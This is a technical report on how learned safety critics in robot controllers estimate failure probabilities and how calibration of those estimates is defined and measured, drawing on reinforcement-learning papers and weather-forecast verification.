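# Calibration of failure-probability estimates in learned controllers

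## Safety critics and how controllers use them

A safety critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates the probability that a robot or other controlled machine will fail, given its current situation. Engineers train it on records of earlier runs, including some that ended in failure. The controller uses the estimate to block risky actions, switch to a backup controller or restrict what the machine learns to do. A critic is well calibrated when its estimates match actual failure rates, so that about 5% of the situations it rates at 5% end in failure.

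A four-legged robot is crossing a floor, and its critic gives a proposed step a 0.05 probability of leading to a fall. That estimate is right if about five runs in a hundred would end in a fall when the robot starts from the same posture and speed, takes the same step, and continues under the same controller. One run can't show whether the estimate is right, since both a fall and no fall are compatible with 0.05.

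### States, policies and failures

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A state, s, describes the machine and its surroundings at one instant, and an action, a, is the command that the controller sends next. In the experiments in *SAC-Loco* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), the controller of a Unitree Go2 quadruped reads joint angles and speeds, the body's rate of rotation and the direction of gravity. Each action is a set of twelve target joint angles, and the controller sends a new one 50 times a second. A policy, π, is the rule that picks an action from the state, or from what the sensors measure of it. A rollout is one run from a starting state to an end.

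The designer also has to define failure by specifying a failure set, the states that count as failed, with an indicator I(s) that equals 1 inside the set and 0 outside it. Zhang and colleagues count a state as failed when the robot's body touches the ground or the robot has fallen over. These states are easy to specify, but the conditions that lead to a fall are hard to write down in advance. That difficulty motivated SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) presented in *Learning to be Safe*. They supply only the 0-or-1 label, and the critic learns which earlier states and actions precede a failure. They also make failure terminal, so each rollout stops at the first failed state and contains at most one.

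Most of the difficulty lies in states that have not failed yet. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary et al., 2024) gives the example of a car one metre from the kerb at 80 km/h. The car has not hit anything, so I(s) is 0, but braking cannot prevent the collision. A good critic has to assign such a state a value close to 1.

### The Bellman equation for risk

In ordinary reinforcement learning a value function gives the total reward to expect over the rest of a rollout. A safety critic has the same form, with the failure indicator in place of the reward:

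Q(s,a) = E[ I(s₀) + γ·I(s₁) + γ²·I(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀ is the present state s, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the later states when the machine takes action a and then follows policy π. E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the world. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later failures. Failure ends the rollout, so at most one of the indicators can be 1. When γ is 1, the sum is therefore 1 for a rollout that fails and 0 for one that doesn't, and its average is exactly the probability of a future failure, as Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recovery RL*. A smaller γ lowers the average, which then no longer equals that probability.

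The same quantity can refer to itself one step later. This is the Bellman equation for risk:

Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy picks there. If s has already failed, the first term is 1 and the factor (1 − I(s)) makes the rest 0, so the risk is 1. Otherwise, the risk is the average risk at the next step, discounted by γ. Suppose γ is 1 and the robot's step leads to a firm stance with probability 0.9 and a stumble with probability 0.1. If the risk is 0.02 from the firm stance and 0.32 from the stumble, the risk of the step is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05.

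### Two ways to train the critic

The direct way to train a safety critic is to let rollouts finish and label them by outcome, which is a Monte Carlo method. Zhang and colleagues do this in simulation. They run a walking policy that yields to pushes, and each time the robot falls, they save the states from the 150 time steps before the fall. They train a second policy to recover from such states. Then they restart the simulator from each saved state, hand control to the recovery policy, and record a 1 if the robot regains its balance and a 0 if it doesn't. The critic learns to predict this label from the sensor readings, so its output is an estimated probability of recovery, which is one minus the estimated probability of failure.

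The labels are real outcomes, which is a major advantage, but each one requires a whole rollout, and restarting from an exact posture in mid-stumble is practical only in a simulator. Each rollout also needs a stopping rule. The legged-robot planner in *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) stops a recovery attempt when the body comes too close to the obstacle, the robot gets past it, locomotion fails, or time runs out, whichever happens first. A timeout is neither a fall nor a recovery, so anyone training a critic on such runs has to choose how to label it.

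Temporal-difference training updates the critic from single transitions, without waiting for the episode to end. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a failure label and the next state, and the target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Say the critic gives 0.05 for the robot's step, the robot takes it and stays upright, and the critic gives 0.08 for the next state and action. With γ at 1, the target is 0.08, and training moves the first estimate some way towards it. Because the target contains one of the critic's own estimates, this is a form of bootstrapping. Only a failed state supplies a label of 1, and its effect spreads to earlier estimates one transition at a time. SQRL and Recovery RL both train this way, minimising the squared gap between estimate and target. Both take the next-state estimate from a target network, a copy of the critic that lags behind, so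 that the targets don't jump with every update. The method can learn from every transition, but errors in one estimate can spread to others.

Training draws repeatedly on past transitions stored in a replay buffer. These are on-policy data if the current policy produced them and off-policy data if they came from another source, such as an earlier version of the policy or a human operator. A Monte Carlo label depends on the policy that finished the run. But a single transition is more reusable, because physics determines the next state for a given state and action, and the trainer can use the current policy to choose the next action, a′.

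Old data can still mislead a critic. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that training on everything since the start makes it too pessimistic, because a careful action looks dangerous if a reckless early policy chose the actions that followed. They keep a large buffer for the task policy and a small one of recent rollouts for the critic, and write that this "seems to" give better estimates of failure probability. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) accept the pessimism in *MESA*, a method for transferring a critic to a robot with altered dynamics. They start with data consisting largely of violations, so the robot begins cautiously, and they expect the estimates to fall as it gathers its own experience.

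### Masking, recovery and constrained learning

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and blocks or replaces an action when the estimated risk is too high. It usually compares Q(s,a) with a threshold ε. Filters differ mainly in what they substitute for a rejected action.

SQRL substitutes another action from the same policy. The mathematical version sets the probability of every action whose estimated failure probability exceeds ε to zero and scales up the others. The implementation draws a batch of candidate actions, discards those above the threshold and samples from the rest. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadruped that had learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and now had to learn to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time during learning, and the same learner without a critic fell about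 three times as often. In a simpler navigation task, the agent took the long way around two lava pits when the threshold was 0.05 and went straight between them when it was 0.2.

Recovery RL uses two policies: a task policy that pursues only the task, and a recovery policy that learns only to lower the critic's estimate. When the task policy's action has an estimate above ε, the machine executes the recovery policy's action instead. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may itself cause a fall, so having an active policy to switch to matters especially for walking machines. Thananjeyan and colleagues pretrain the critic and the recovery policy on deliberately collected violations. For a simulated gripper near a stack of blocks, they used 20,000 transitions, 363 of them violations. On a surgical robot steering its tip past obstacles by camera, they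 report a ratio of successes to violations about three times that of the next best method, from three runs of each method.

The breakdown of the remaining violations is more informative about the critic. In the block task, over 95% happened with the recovery policy already in control, so the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. In the camera-guided task on the physical robot, none did, because the critic had allowed the actions that led to the collisions.

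The third use changes the policy during training. The learner minimises its usual loss plus a penalty, λ · (average Q − ε). The multiplier λ grows while the critic's average risk estimate is above ε and shrinks while it is below, so the policy shifts towards actions with acceptable estimated risk. This is a Lagrangian method, named after a standard technique for constrained optimisation. Used alone, it does not check each action before the controller takes it. SQRL combines it with masking.

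Current systems follow the design of the two 2020 systems, though the idea is older. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2008 paper that paired a learned safety function with a backup policy. SAC-Loco switches to its recovery policy when the estimated chance of recovery drops below 0.9. Under simulated pushes of 300 to 600 newtons, it kept the robot upright 90.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% when a fixed rule based on the body's rotation rate triggered the switch. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, apply the Recovery RL scheme to a robot arm that learns to plug in a USB connector. Their filter also switches to the recovery policy when too little training data supports the critic's estimate. The arm averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour training session, compared with 35 for an SQRL-style critic using the same recovery policy. Without the data-support trigger, the average was 32, so the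 trigger accounted for most of the reduction.

Developers can also use critics before deployment. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026), from the robot maker ANYbotics, uses predicted safety cost to choose the terrain and disturbances for training a walking policy.

### Why the scale matters as well as the ranking

Suppose three possible steps have true failure probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.16. One critic outputs these numbers, and another outputs half of each (0.01, 0.04 and 0.08). Both critics rank the steps in the same order, but a controller with a threshold of 0.1 blocks the third step if it uses the first critic and allows it if it uses the second. With the second critic, a robot that its owner has set to tolerate a 10% chance of failure can therefore take a step that fails 16% of the time.

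For some purposes, a critic only needs to rank actions correctly. SQRL's fallback takes the candidate with the lowest estimated failure probability, so two critics that rank the candidates the same way lead to the same choice, even if their estimates differ. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proposition that replacing a rejected action with the lowest-risk permitted one does not raise predicted risk. The proposition assumes consistent ranking, up to a bounded error.

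Designers can also treat the critic's output as a score and tune the threshold until the machine behaves well. Sue and colleagues do this openly, with a critic that estimates a specially designed reward rather than a probability. In theory the right threshold is zero, but in practice they raise it until the filter is cautious enough. Designers often tune thresholds in the same way when the critic nominally estimates a probability. Thananjeyan and colleagues set the threshold ε separately for each task, at values from 0.05 to 0.35. Shithil and Liu use 50 successful and 50 failed validation rollouts to arrive at thresholds of 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65 for their three tasks. Interpreted as a probability, a threshold of 0.65 would permit an action that ends in a violation 64% of the time. It is better interpreted as a cut-off on a score. Task success was fairly insensitive to the exact cut-off, since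 moving both of the filter's thresholds by 20% changed it by less than 9%.

Tuning the cut-off works, but it requires data that includes failures. Srinivasan and colleagues tune theirs in the pre-training environment because tuning on the real task would be unsafe. An owner also can't learn from a tuned cut-off how often the machine will fail.

Some controllers have no threshold to tune. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that multiplies the policy's probability for each multi-step manoeuvre by the critic's estimate that the manoeuvre will finish safely, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the policy is indifferent between two manoeuvres with true safety probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90. With an accurate critic, the riskier one has a 48% chance of selection. A critic that outputs 0.99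 and 0.45 ranks them correctly but cuts that chance to 31%. In a simulated driving grid, the method reduced violations by 83% relative to a Lagrangian baseline. The paper's evidence for the critic's accuracy consists of heat maps that show the dangerous areas in the right places, which tests the critic's ranking rather than its calibration.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that SQRL's masking keeps the discounted probability of failure below ε. The proof's first assumption is that the trained critic's estimate equals the true expected failure probability for every state and action the machine has experienced. They say they don't make this assumption in their experiments.

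## Which failure probability a critic estimates

That proof assumes the critic's estimate equals the true failure probability, but this assumption is definite only once someone specifies which failure probability is meant. "This robot has a 5% chance of failing" is incomplete in the same way as "a 5% chance of rain" with no place or day. Before counting failures over many runs from comparable situations, an engineer has to define the failure event by choosing which outcomes count, when the counting stops and which policy controls the robot until then. The engineer also has to decide which situations are comparable, and that depends on the information the critic receives. Two critics can give different estimates for the same robot at the same instant and both be right, because the estimates refer to different events.

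### Unfinished tasks, harm and labels

Roboticists use "failure" to mean either leaving a task unfinished or causing harm. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier work uses the first meaning. Under that definition, a household robot that gets stuck at a doorway has failed even though it hurt nobody, and one that splashes someone while delivering soup has succeeded. A safety filter needs the probability of harm, which a critic trained on task-completion labels doesn't estimate, however accurately it predicts unfinished tasks.

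They instead use the probability that part of the robot, or something it is carrying, harms a particular person or object, given that the robot has already malfunctioned. They assume that malfunctions are inevitable and don't estimate how often they happen. Suppose a robot carrying a bottle of hot water drops it on one trip in 50, and a dropped bottle scalds a bystander 30% of the time. The probability in their formula is 0.3, while the chance of a scald on any one trip is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. They then multiply the probability by a severity score, so that hot coffee counts for more than iced water. The product is useful for planning a path, but it is no longer a frequency, so nobody could check it by counting accidents.

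Some harms are also hard to define in terms of positions and speeds. *Generalizing safety beyond collision-avoidance via latent-space reachability analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses failures such as spills, which are easy to recognise from observations but very hard to specify by hand. If a person or an image classifier supplies the labels, the critic learns to predict whether the labeller will report a failure. If the labeller misses one spill in five and raises no false alarms, a critic perfectly calibrated to the labels outputs 0.08 where the real spill rate is 0.10.

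### The horizon and the discount factor

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of falling at every step, whatever it has done before. Its chance of falling within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, and its chance of falling eventually is 1. A perfect critic with a discount factor of 0.99 returns neither number. Write h for the chance of a fall per step and Q for the value of a robot that is still standing. At the next step it either falls, which is worth 1, or stands, which is worth Q again, and the discount factor γ multiplies both:

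Q = γ · [h + (1 − h) · Q], so Q = γh / (1 − γ(1 − h)) = 0.0099 / 0.0199 = 0.497

All three numbers are exact, but an engineer who compared the critic's output with the share of runs that fall within 100 steps would wrongly conclude that the critic underestimates the probability of failure by more than a fifth.

The discounted value is still an exact probability, but of failing before a random stop. If a random draw ends the run with probability 1 − γ before each step, a fall at step k counts only if the run has survived k draws. This happens with probability γᵏ, which is the weight that discounting gives to that fall. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, also mention reading γ as the probability that an episode continues, for a related equation. With γ at 0.99, the random stop comes after 99 steps on average, but about half of the runs stop before the 69th. An engineer could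 test a discounted critic as it stands by drawing a random stopping time for each test run and counting only the failures that come before it.

No general rule converts a discounted value into a probability of failure by a fixed deadline. For this robot, 0.497 matches the chance of a fall within about 68 steps, but that match depends on the robot's constant risk. A robot that is certain to fall at exactly the 69th step has a discounted value of 0.50, and one with an even chance of falling at the next step and no danger after that has a value of 0.495. A filter with a single threshold would treat the two almost identically, even though only the first is certain to fall. The first does leave time to intervene, which is one reason to use a discount.

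The duration of a step depends on how often the controller issues commands. With γ = 0.99, the average horizon is 100 steps, which is about two seconds at 50 commands a second and more than three at 30. Srinivasan and colleagues describe their critic's target as the "true probability" of a future failure and, a few lines later, as a discounted probability, but the two are the same only when γ is 1. They introduce the discount to limit how far back the failure signal spreads.

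Setting γ to 1 creates its own problem if the robot never stops operating. The conference version of *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero from every state, unless some policy can avoid failure almost surely. When it is zero, every state has a failure probability of 1, so the critic can't distinguish a stumbling robot from one standing firmly. Fixed-length runs avoid this problem, but the failure probability then depends on the time remaining. If a robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, its chance of falling before the end of a 200-step run is 0.866 at the start and 0.096 ten steps from the end, even if its posture is the same. A critic that doesn't receive the time remaining can only output an average of such probabilities.

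Finite test runs are also a problem for critics that estimate the probability of failure over an unlimited future. When labeling their data, Chen and colleagues assume that a robot that is safe at the end of a rollout will stay safe. They acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, which could bias the labels.

Even with a fixed deadline of k steps, being unsafe at step k is different from being unsafe at any step up to k. Suppose a car has a 5% chance of being outside its lane at each of the next ten steps. The chance that it is outside at some point can't be calculated from those ten probabilities alone, because it is 5% if the same runs are outside the lane at every step and 50% if a different 5% of runs are outside at each step.

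If failure is terminal, the probability of being in a failed state at step k equals the probability of having failed by step k, because a failed run stays failed. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) lets runs continue after a violation, so it counts a rollout as failed if any violation occurs. It takes the maximum of the 0-or-1 violation indicator over each rollout, then averages these maxima across rollouts. The discounted sum of costs that many constrained learners use is not a failure probability, because it grows with the number and size of violations and can exceed 1.

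### The policy that finishes the run

Suppose a robot has one foot on a wet tile. If its walking policy continues unsupervised, 40 runs in 100 end in a fall. If the recovery policy takes over at once and keeps control, 5 in 100 do. If the robot runs as shipped, with a safety filter that switches between the two policies, 12 in 100 do. A critic that outputs 0.05 is right about the recovery policy, but its estimate is far too low for the other two cases.

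The risk under the nominal policy, which pursues the task with no filter, shows how much the filter has to prevent. The risk under the backup policy shows whether switching now can still save the robot. The SAC-Loco quadruped's critic estimates this risk, since its labels come from runs that the recovery policy finished. An owner who wants to know how often the robot will fall needs the risk under the filtered policy. This is the hardest of the three to estimate, because the robot's actions under the filter depend on the critic's estimates.

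Srinivasan and colleagues' critic estimates the risk of taking an action and then following the filtered policy, which uses SQRL's masking with threshold ε. This definition is circular, but training can handle that by updating the critic and the masked policy together. The correct estimate also depends on ε. If an engineer trains the critic with ε at 0.1 and later loosens the filter to 0.2, the critic's estimates still describe the earlier, more cautious policy, so they can be wrong even though neither the robot nor the critic has changed.

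Ganai and colleagues separate the risk under a given policy from the risk under the safest available policy. The second measures how dangerous the situation is regardless of the policy, as when a car is about to hit the kerb whoever drives. However, they define the safest policy as the one with the lowest expected discounted cost, and cost includes the size of violations. A policy that often brushes a wall may have a lower expected cost than one that rarely crashes into it, so the "safest" policy need not have the lowest probability of a violation.

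### Margins and barrier scores

Many learned safety functions measure a margin, not a probability of failure over any horizon. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes which states a system can keep safe, the value of a state is the worst future reading of a safety signal. Chen and colleagues learn such a value for a Unitree G1 humanoid that has to avoid a moving ball. Leaving balance aside, their signal is 1 if the ball hits the robot and 0 if it comes within a set distance without touching, and it falls to −1 as the ball moves out to twice that distance. The sign of the value shows whether a violation is coming, and its size shows how near the robot gets to one.

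That works well when each state has one possible future. When the future is uncertain, a network trained by least squares learns the average, which combines likelihood and severity. Suppose that from one position the ball always passes at one and a half times the set distance, so the worst signal is always −0.5. From another position, it hits the robot one time in four (a signal of 1) and otherwise stays far away (a signal of −1), so the average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5. Both positions have the same value, but the collision probability is 0 from the first and 25% from the second.

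A control barrier function assigns each state a score, and the controller can keep the system in the region where scores are non-negative. Multiplying every score by ten leaves that region unchanged, so a score of 0.3 does not indicate how often the system will fail. Researchers have extended barrier functions to random systems and derived lower bounds on the probability of staying safe, but Jang and colleagues describe those bounds as often too conservative. A score can still be accurate as a safety margin, such as clearance in metres, which an engineer can measure directly.

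### EigenSafe and the decay of survival

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, start from survival probability itself. Let Z(t,x) be the probability that the system, starting in state x and following policy π, has not failed after t steps. At t = 0 it is 1 for every safe state, and for failed states it is always 0. After that,

Z(t+1, x) = E[ Z(t, x′) ]

where x′ is the next state. The chance of surviving t + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the chance of surviving t more. There is no discount factor, and t states the deadline openly.

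Computing Z separately for every t would be laborious, and the paper's main idea is a shortcut from linear algebra. When the number of states is finite, the recursion multiplies a list of survival probabilities by the same matrix at each step. After many multiplications by one matrix, a list of numbers settles into a fixed pattern and then shrinks by a fixed factor each time. The pattern is the dominant eigenvector, and the factor is its eigenvalue. For continuous states the pattern is a function φ(x), the dominant eigenfunction, and for large t

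Z(t,x) ≈ c · φ(x) · γᵗ

Here γ is the eigenvalue, a property of the robot and its policy, rather than a discount factor that an engineer chooses. After many steps, γ is the fraction of surviving runs that survive one more step. The constant c is the same for all states.

For example, suppose a robot has only two unfailed states, a firm stance and a stumble. From a firm stance, the next step leads to another firm stance with probability 0.90, a stumble with probability 0.08 and a fall with probability 0.02. From a stumble, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, in the same order. The eigenvalue is 0.953. Scaling φ so that its largest value is 1 gives φ = 1 for the firm stance, φ = 0.664 for the stumble and c = 1.033.

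| Steps survived | Probability from a firm stance | Probability from a stumble | φ of the stumble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.664 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.664 |

The survival probabilities fall sharply over time while φ stays constant, so φ gives only their ratio correctly. In the long run, a stumbling robot is about two thirds as likely to survive as a steady one.

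The conference version has a larger example on a grid. Each cell has an arrow, and the system moves along it with probability 0.6. It stays put or moves to one of the other three neighbours, each with probability 0.1. Entering a grey cell or leaving the map counts as failure. Jang and colleagues plot survival from three cells on a logarithmic scale, and all three curves end up with the same slope, which γ determines. The values of φ range from 0.286 to 1.000. In the long run, a cell with φ = 0.286 has 28.6% of the best cell's chance of survival, not a 28.6% chance of survival.

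The approximation requires a bounded safe region, transition probabilities that vary smoothly, and some number of steps in which the system could get from any safe state to any part of the safe region. Jang and colleagues argue that ordinary noise makes this realistic. Tasks with irreversible steps are harder to fit to these conditions. In the robot-arm trial added in the 2026 version, for example, the arm cannot return almonds to the bowl after pouring them into the pan. The formula is also less accurate over short horizons. In the two-state example, it gives a 0.65 probability of surviving one step from a stumble, when the true figure is 0.70, though the error is negligible by the tenth step. A filter that has to react to a fall in the next few steps therefore relies on the formula where it is least accurate.

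The learning method imitates power iteration, a standard procedure for finding a dominant eigenvector. Power iteration starts with any positive guess, applies the recursion once, divides the result by its largest entry and repeats. For the two-state robot, a first guess of (1, 1) becomes (0.98, 0.70), and dividing by 0.98 gives (1, 0.714). The next two rounds give (1, 0.672) and (1, 0.665). The divisors, 0.98, 0.957 and 0.954, approach the eigenvalue.

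Jang and colleagues turn this equation into a loss for training a neural network on recorded transitions. The network ψ(x,u) scores a state x and an action u, and the number γ is trained along with it. The loss penalises the squared difference between ψ at the next state and action and γ times ψ at the present ones, with the next value set to 0 if the system has failed. As in ordinary temporal-difference training, the next value is treated as a fixed target. A second term keeps the largest ψ in the data near 1, because a network that outputs 0 everywhere would otherwise satisfy the equation. An optional third term penalises negative outputs. This steers training away from the false solutions that a real-valued network could reach, which all take both positive and negative values.

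The 2026 abstract presents EigenSafe as a response to the lack of "a well-calibrated safety critic that is tied to the actual safety probability". Its critic is tied to that probability, more closely than a margin or a barrier score is. But the second loss term sets the scale of ψ by convention, so ψ gives only relative safety. Converting it to a probability also requires a deadline t, the constant c, which the loss doesn't estimate, and an accurate eigenvalue γ. Because c is a single number for the whole system, a modest batch of rollouts could be enough to estimate it. γ must be estimated more precisely because its errors compound. Over 200 steps, γᵗ is 0.13 if γ is 0.990 and 0.37 if γ is 0.995.

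There is some evidence that learned eigenvalues are off by that much. In their 2025 version, Jang and colleagues report that the learned value was often above 1, which is impossible for a survival rate. For a simple simulated system without noise, they obtained 1.0042 instead of the true value of 1, and 1.0042 raised to the 200th power is 2.3. In the later version, they describe overestimates of safety in some areas before the policy, which is trained at the same time, has stabilized.

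Neither version compares predicted failure rates with measured ones, in the main text or in the appendices. An appendix table uses the word "calibrated" next to a theorem that φ is positive everywhere in the safe region, with the explanation that the safety probability is always positive too. A function that returned 0.5 for every state would also meet that condition. The experiments compare task reward with the time until the first failure, and Jang and colleagues attribute their good results to more accurate safety assessment without measuring that accuracy. The results are evidence that the scores rank states and actions usefully. The rollouts record survival times, the kind of data needed to check γ.

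### What the critic can see

This report has so far treated the failure probability as a property of the robot's state. Ganai and colleagues observe that in a deterministic system this probability is always 0 or 1, because a fixed policy either leads to a violation from a given state or it doesn't. An estimate of 0.05 would then seem to be wrong in every case.

It isn't wrong if the critic can't see the whole state. Suppose that a robot walks down corridors that look identical to its camera, and that 5 in 100 have a film of water on the floor. It always falls on the wet floors and never on the dry ones. With a sensor that detects water, the right estimate is 1 or 0. With the camera alone it is 0.05, and a critic that outputs 0.05 for every corridor is correct. In general, for an observation o,

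P(failure | o) = Σ P(s | o) · P(failure | s)

where the sum runs over the states s that could lie behind the observation. The second factor belongs to the robot and its policy. The first depends on where the robot works. If its owner moves it to a building where 20 corridors in 100 are wet, the correct estimate for the same image rises to 0.20, although no pixel has changed. A "true probability" of failure for a camera image is therefore always relative to a set of places and conditions.

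The choice of inputs also matters for the recursions, because both the Bellman equation for risk and the survival recursion assume that the state includes everything that affects the future. In the almond trial, the EigenSafe critic receives 776 numbers: features from two camera images, the position and orientation of the gripper, and how far it is open. None of them is a speed, so a bowl that has just started to slip may look like one in a firm grip. An engineer could still estimate the probability of failure given those 776 numbers by counting outcomes, but the recursion is no longer guaranteed to converge to it.

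If a simulator's physics and the policy are both deterministic, every run from the same exact state ends the same way, so the measured failure rate can only be 0% or 100%. To get anything in between, the engineer has to vary something that isn't in the critic's input, such as the friction, the sensor noise or the next push. Chen and colleagues start each rollout with a random disturbance that drives the humanoid towards unsafe states, because they need examples of failure. Failure rates measured this way are correct for robots that meet such disturbances as often as the simulated one does, but too high for a robot that meets them less often, such as one working in an empty warehouse.

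## What it means for estimates to match failure rates

Once an engineer has fixed the failure event, the critic's inputs and the conditions of use, a formula can state exactly what calibration requires. Among situations that receive the same estimate, the fraction that ends in failure has to equal that estimate, whatever its value:

P(F = 1 | q(X) = p) = p, for every estimate p

X is the critic's input in a situation drawn at random from those the robot meets in use, q(X) is the critic's estimate, and F is 1 if the failure event follows and 0 if it doesn't. The bar means "given that". For example, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) estimates how likely a racing car that steers by camera is to stay on the track for five seconds after an image. If the critic is calibrated, the car leaves the track within five seconds after one in five of the images that receive a 0.2 chance of failure.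 Those images can include both a sharp bend at low speed and a gentle bend at high speed.

### Origins in weather forecasting

Most of this theory comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained after only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but set the high probabilities too high, and Brier recommended adjusting the scale. He also warned that a close match between forecasts and frequencies would not by itself show that the forecasts were useful.

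*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the definition of calibration that statisticians still use, under which 30% of the events that a forecaster rates at 30% should happen in the long run. It reports that Murphy and Winkler had found by 1977 that experienced weather forecasters were generally well calibrated. Dawid notes that we can check this without knowing the true probability of rain on a particular day. An engineer can likewise test a robot's critic without deciding whether a particular step really had a 5% chance of ending in a fall, because the definition refers only to estimates and outcomes. But Dawid describes calibration as a minimal property, since a forecaster who quoted the long-term frequency of rain every day would also be calibrated.

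### Three critics with the same failure rate

Suppose that 10% of a robot's fast turns end in a fall. Critic A outputs 0.10 for every turn. Critic B outputs 0.55 for a tenth of the turns, 55% of which end in a fall, and 0.05 for the rest, 5% of which end in a fall. Critic C splits the turns into the same two groups as B but outputs 0.90 and 0.20. Only A and B are calibrated, since C's estimates are higher than the fall rate in both groups.

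The Brier score is the average of (q(X) − F)², the squared difference between estimate and outcome, so lower is better. (Brier's original version also added the squared error for the opposite outcome, such as "no rain" in a rain forecast, which doubles the values.) A scores 0.09, because the 10% of turns that fail contribute 0.9² each and the others 0.1². B scores 0.0675. C scores 0.10, which is worse than A, even though A can't distinguish one turn from another.

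A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 explains these scores. Take all the turns that received the estimate p, and let f be the fraction of them that fail. Each failure contributes (1 − p)² and each success p², so the average contribution is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

Only the term (p − f)² depends on the estimate, and it is zero when p = f. No critic can lower its expected score by outputting anything but the failure rate. Brier wanted this property, because other scoring systems tempted forecasters to state something they didn't believe. The next step is to average over all the estimates. The average of f(1 − f) equals f̄(1 − f̄), where f̄ is the overall failure rate, minus the spread of the separate failure rates around f̄. The result is

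Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − f̄)² + f̄(1 − f̄)

Meteorologists call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability is a penalty, and it is zero for a calibrated critic. Resolution is a credit for separating the turns into groups with different failure rates. Uncertainty depends only on the overall failure rate, so it is the same for all three critics.

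| Critic | Estimates | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.55 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| C | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

C's reliability term, for instance, is 0.1 × 0.35² + 0.9 × 0.15² = 0.0325.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by subtracting scores. Reliability is the reduction in Brier score from replacing each forecast value with the failure frequency observed when that value was forecast. Resolution is how much lower this corrected forecast scores than a constant forecast of the overall failure rate. Here B is the corrected version of C, and A is the constant forecast, so C's reliability is 0.10 − 0.0675 = 0.0325 and its resolution is 0.09 − 0.0675 = 0.0225, as in the table.

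Discrimination concerns only how the estimates rank turns. A common measure compares every failed turn with every turn that didn't fail and gives the share of pairs in which the failed turn had the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. B and C both reach 75%, and A gets 50%, the level expected by chance. Accuracy, in the usual machine-learning sense, is the share of correct yes-or-no predictions. If an estimate above 0.5 counts as predicting a fall, A is right 90% of the time and B and C are both right 91% of the time, so accuracy barely distinguishes A from the other two and doesn't distinguish B from C.

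Calibration can also be easier to achieve than accuracy. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* found in its experiments that, over longer horizons, predicting calibrated chances of safety was easier than predicting whether the system would be safe. A likely reason is that a critic can stay calibrated by moving its estimates towards the overall rate when the distant future is hard to predict, whereas yes-or-no predictions become wrong more often.

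Another difference between A and C is that relabelling the outputs can repair only C. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but can't improve resolution. An engineer who knows C's actual failure rates can turn it into B by changing 0.90 to 0.55 and 0.20 to 0.05. A gives every case the same estimate, so relabelling it can't separate riskier cases from safer ones. *Calibeating* (2022) gives a starker example of how two calibrated forecasters can differ. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is calibrated, and in the long run so is one who always says 50%. The first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

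### Stricter and looser forms of calibration

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes calibration using a test in which an auditor receives either real or simulated records and tries to tell which they are. The simulated records replace each real outcome with the toss of a weighted coin, so a turn rated at 0.05 is recorded as a fall with probability 0.05. If the critic is calibrated, an auditor who sees only estimates and outcomes can't tell the two apart, however many records there are. This makes stricter and looser forms of calibration easy to compare, because under a stricter form the records must be indistinguishable even to an auditor who sees more.

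An auditor who sees only the outcomes can check only the overall average, E[q(X)] = P(F = 1). This requirement is very weak. A critic can meet it by assigning B's estimates at random, 0.55 to a tenth of the turns and 0.05 to the rest, even though 10% of the turns in each group fail.

Ordinary calibration rules out that critic, but it still lets errors cancel among turns with the same estimate. Suppose a robot makes 80% of its turns on dry floors, where 1% end in a fall, and 20% on wet floors, where 21% do. If the critic estimates a 0.05 probability of falling for every turn, it is perfectly calibrated, because the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.05. A filter with a threshold of 0.10 then allows every turn, including those on wet floors, where the failure rate is 0.21.

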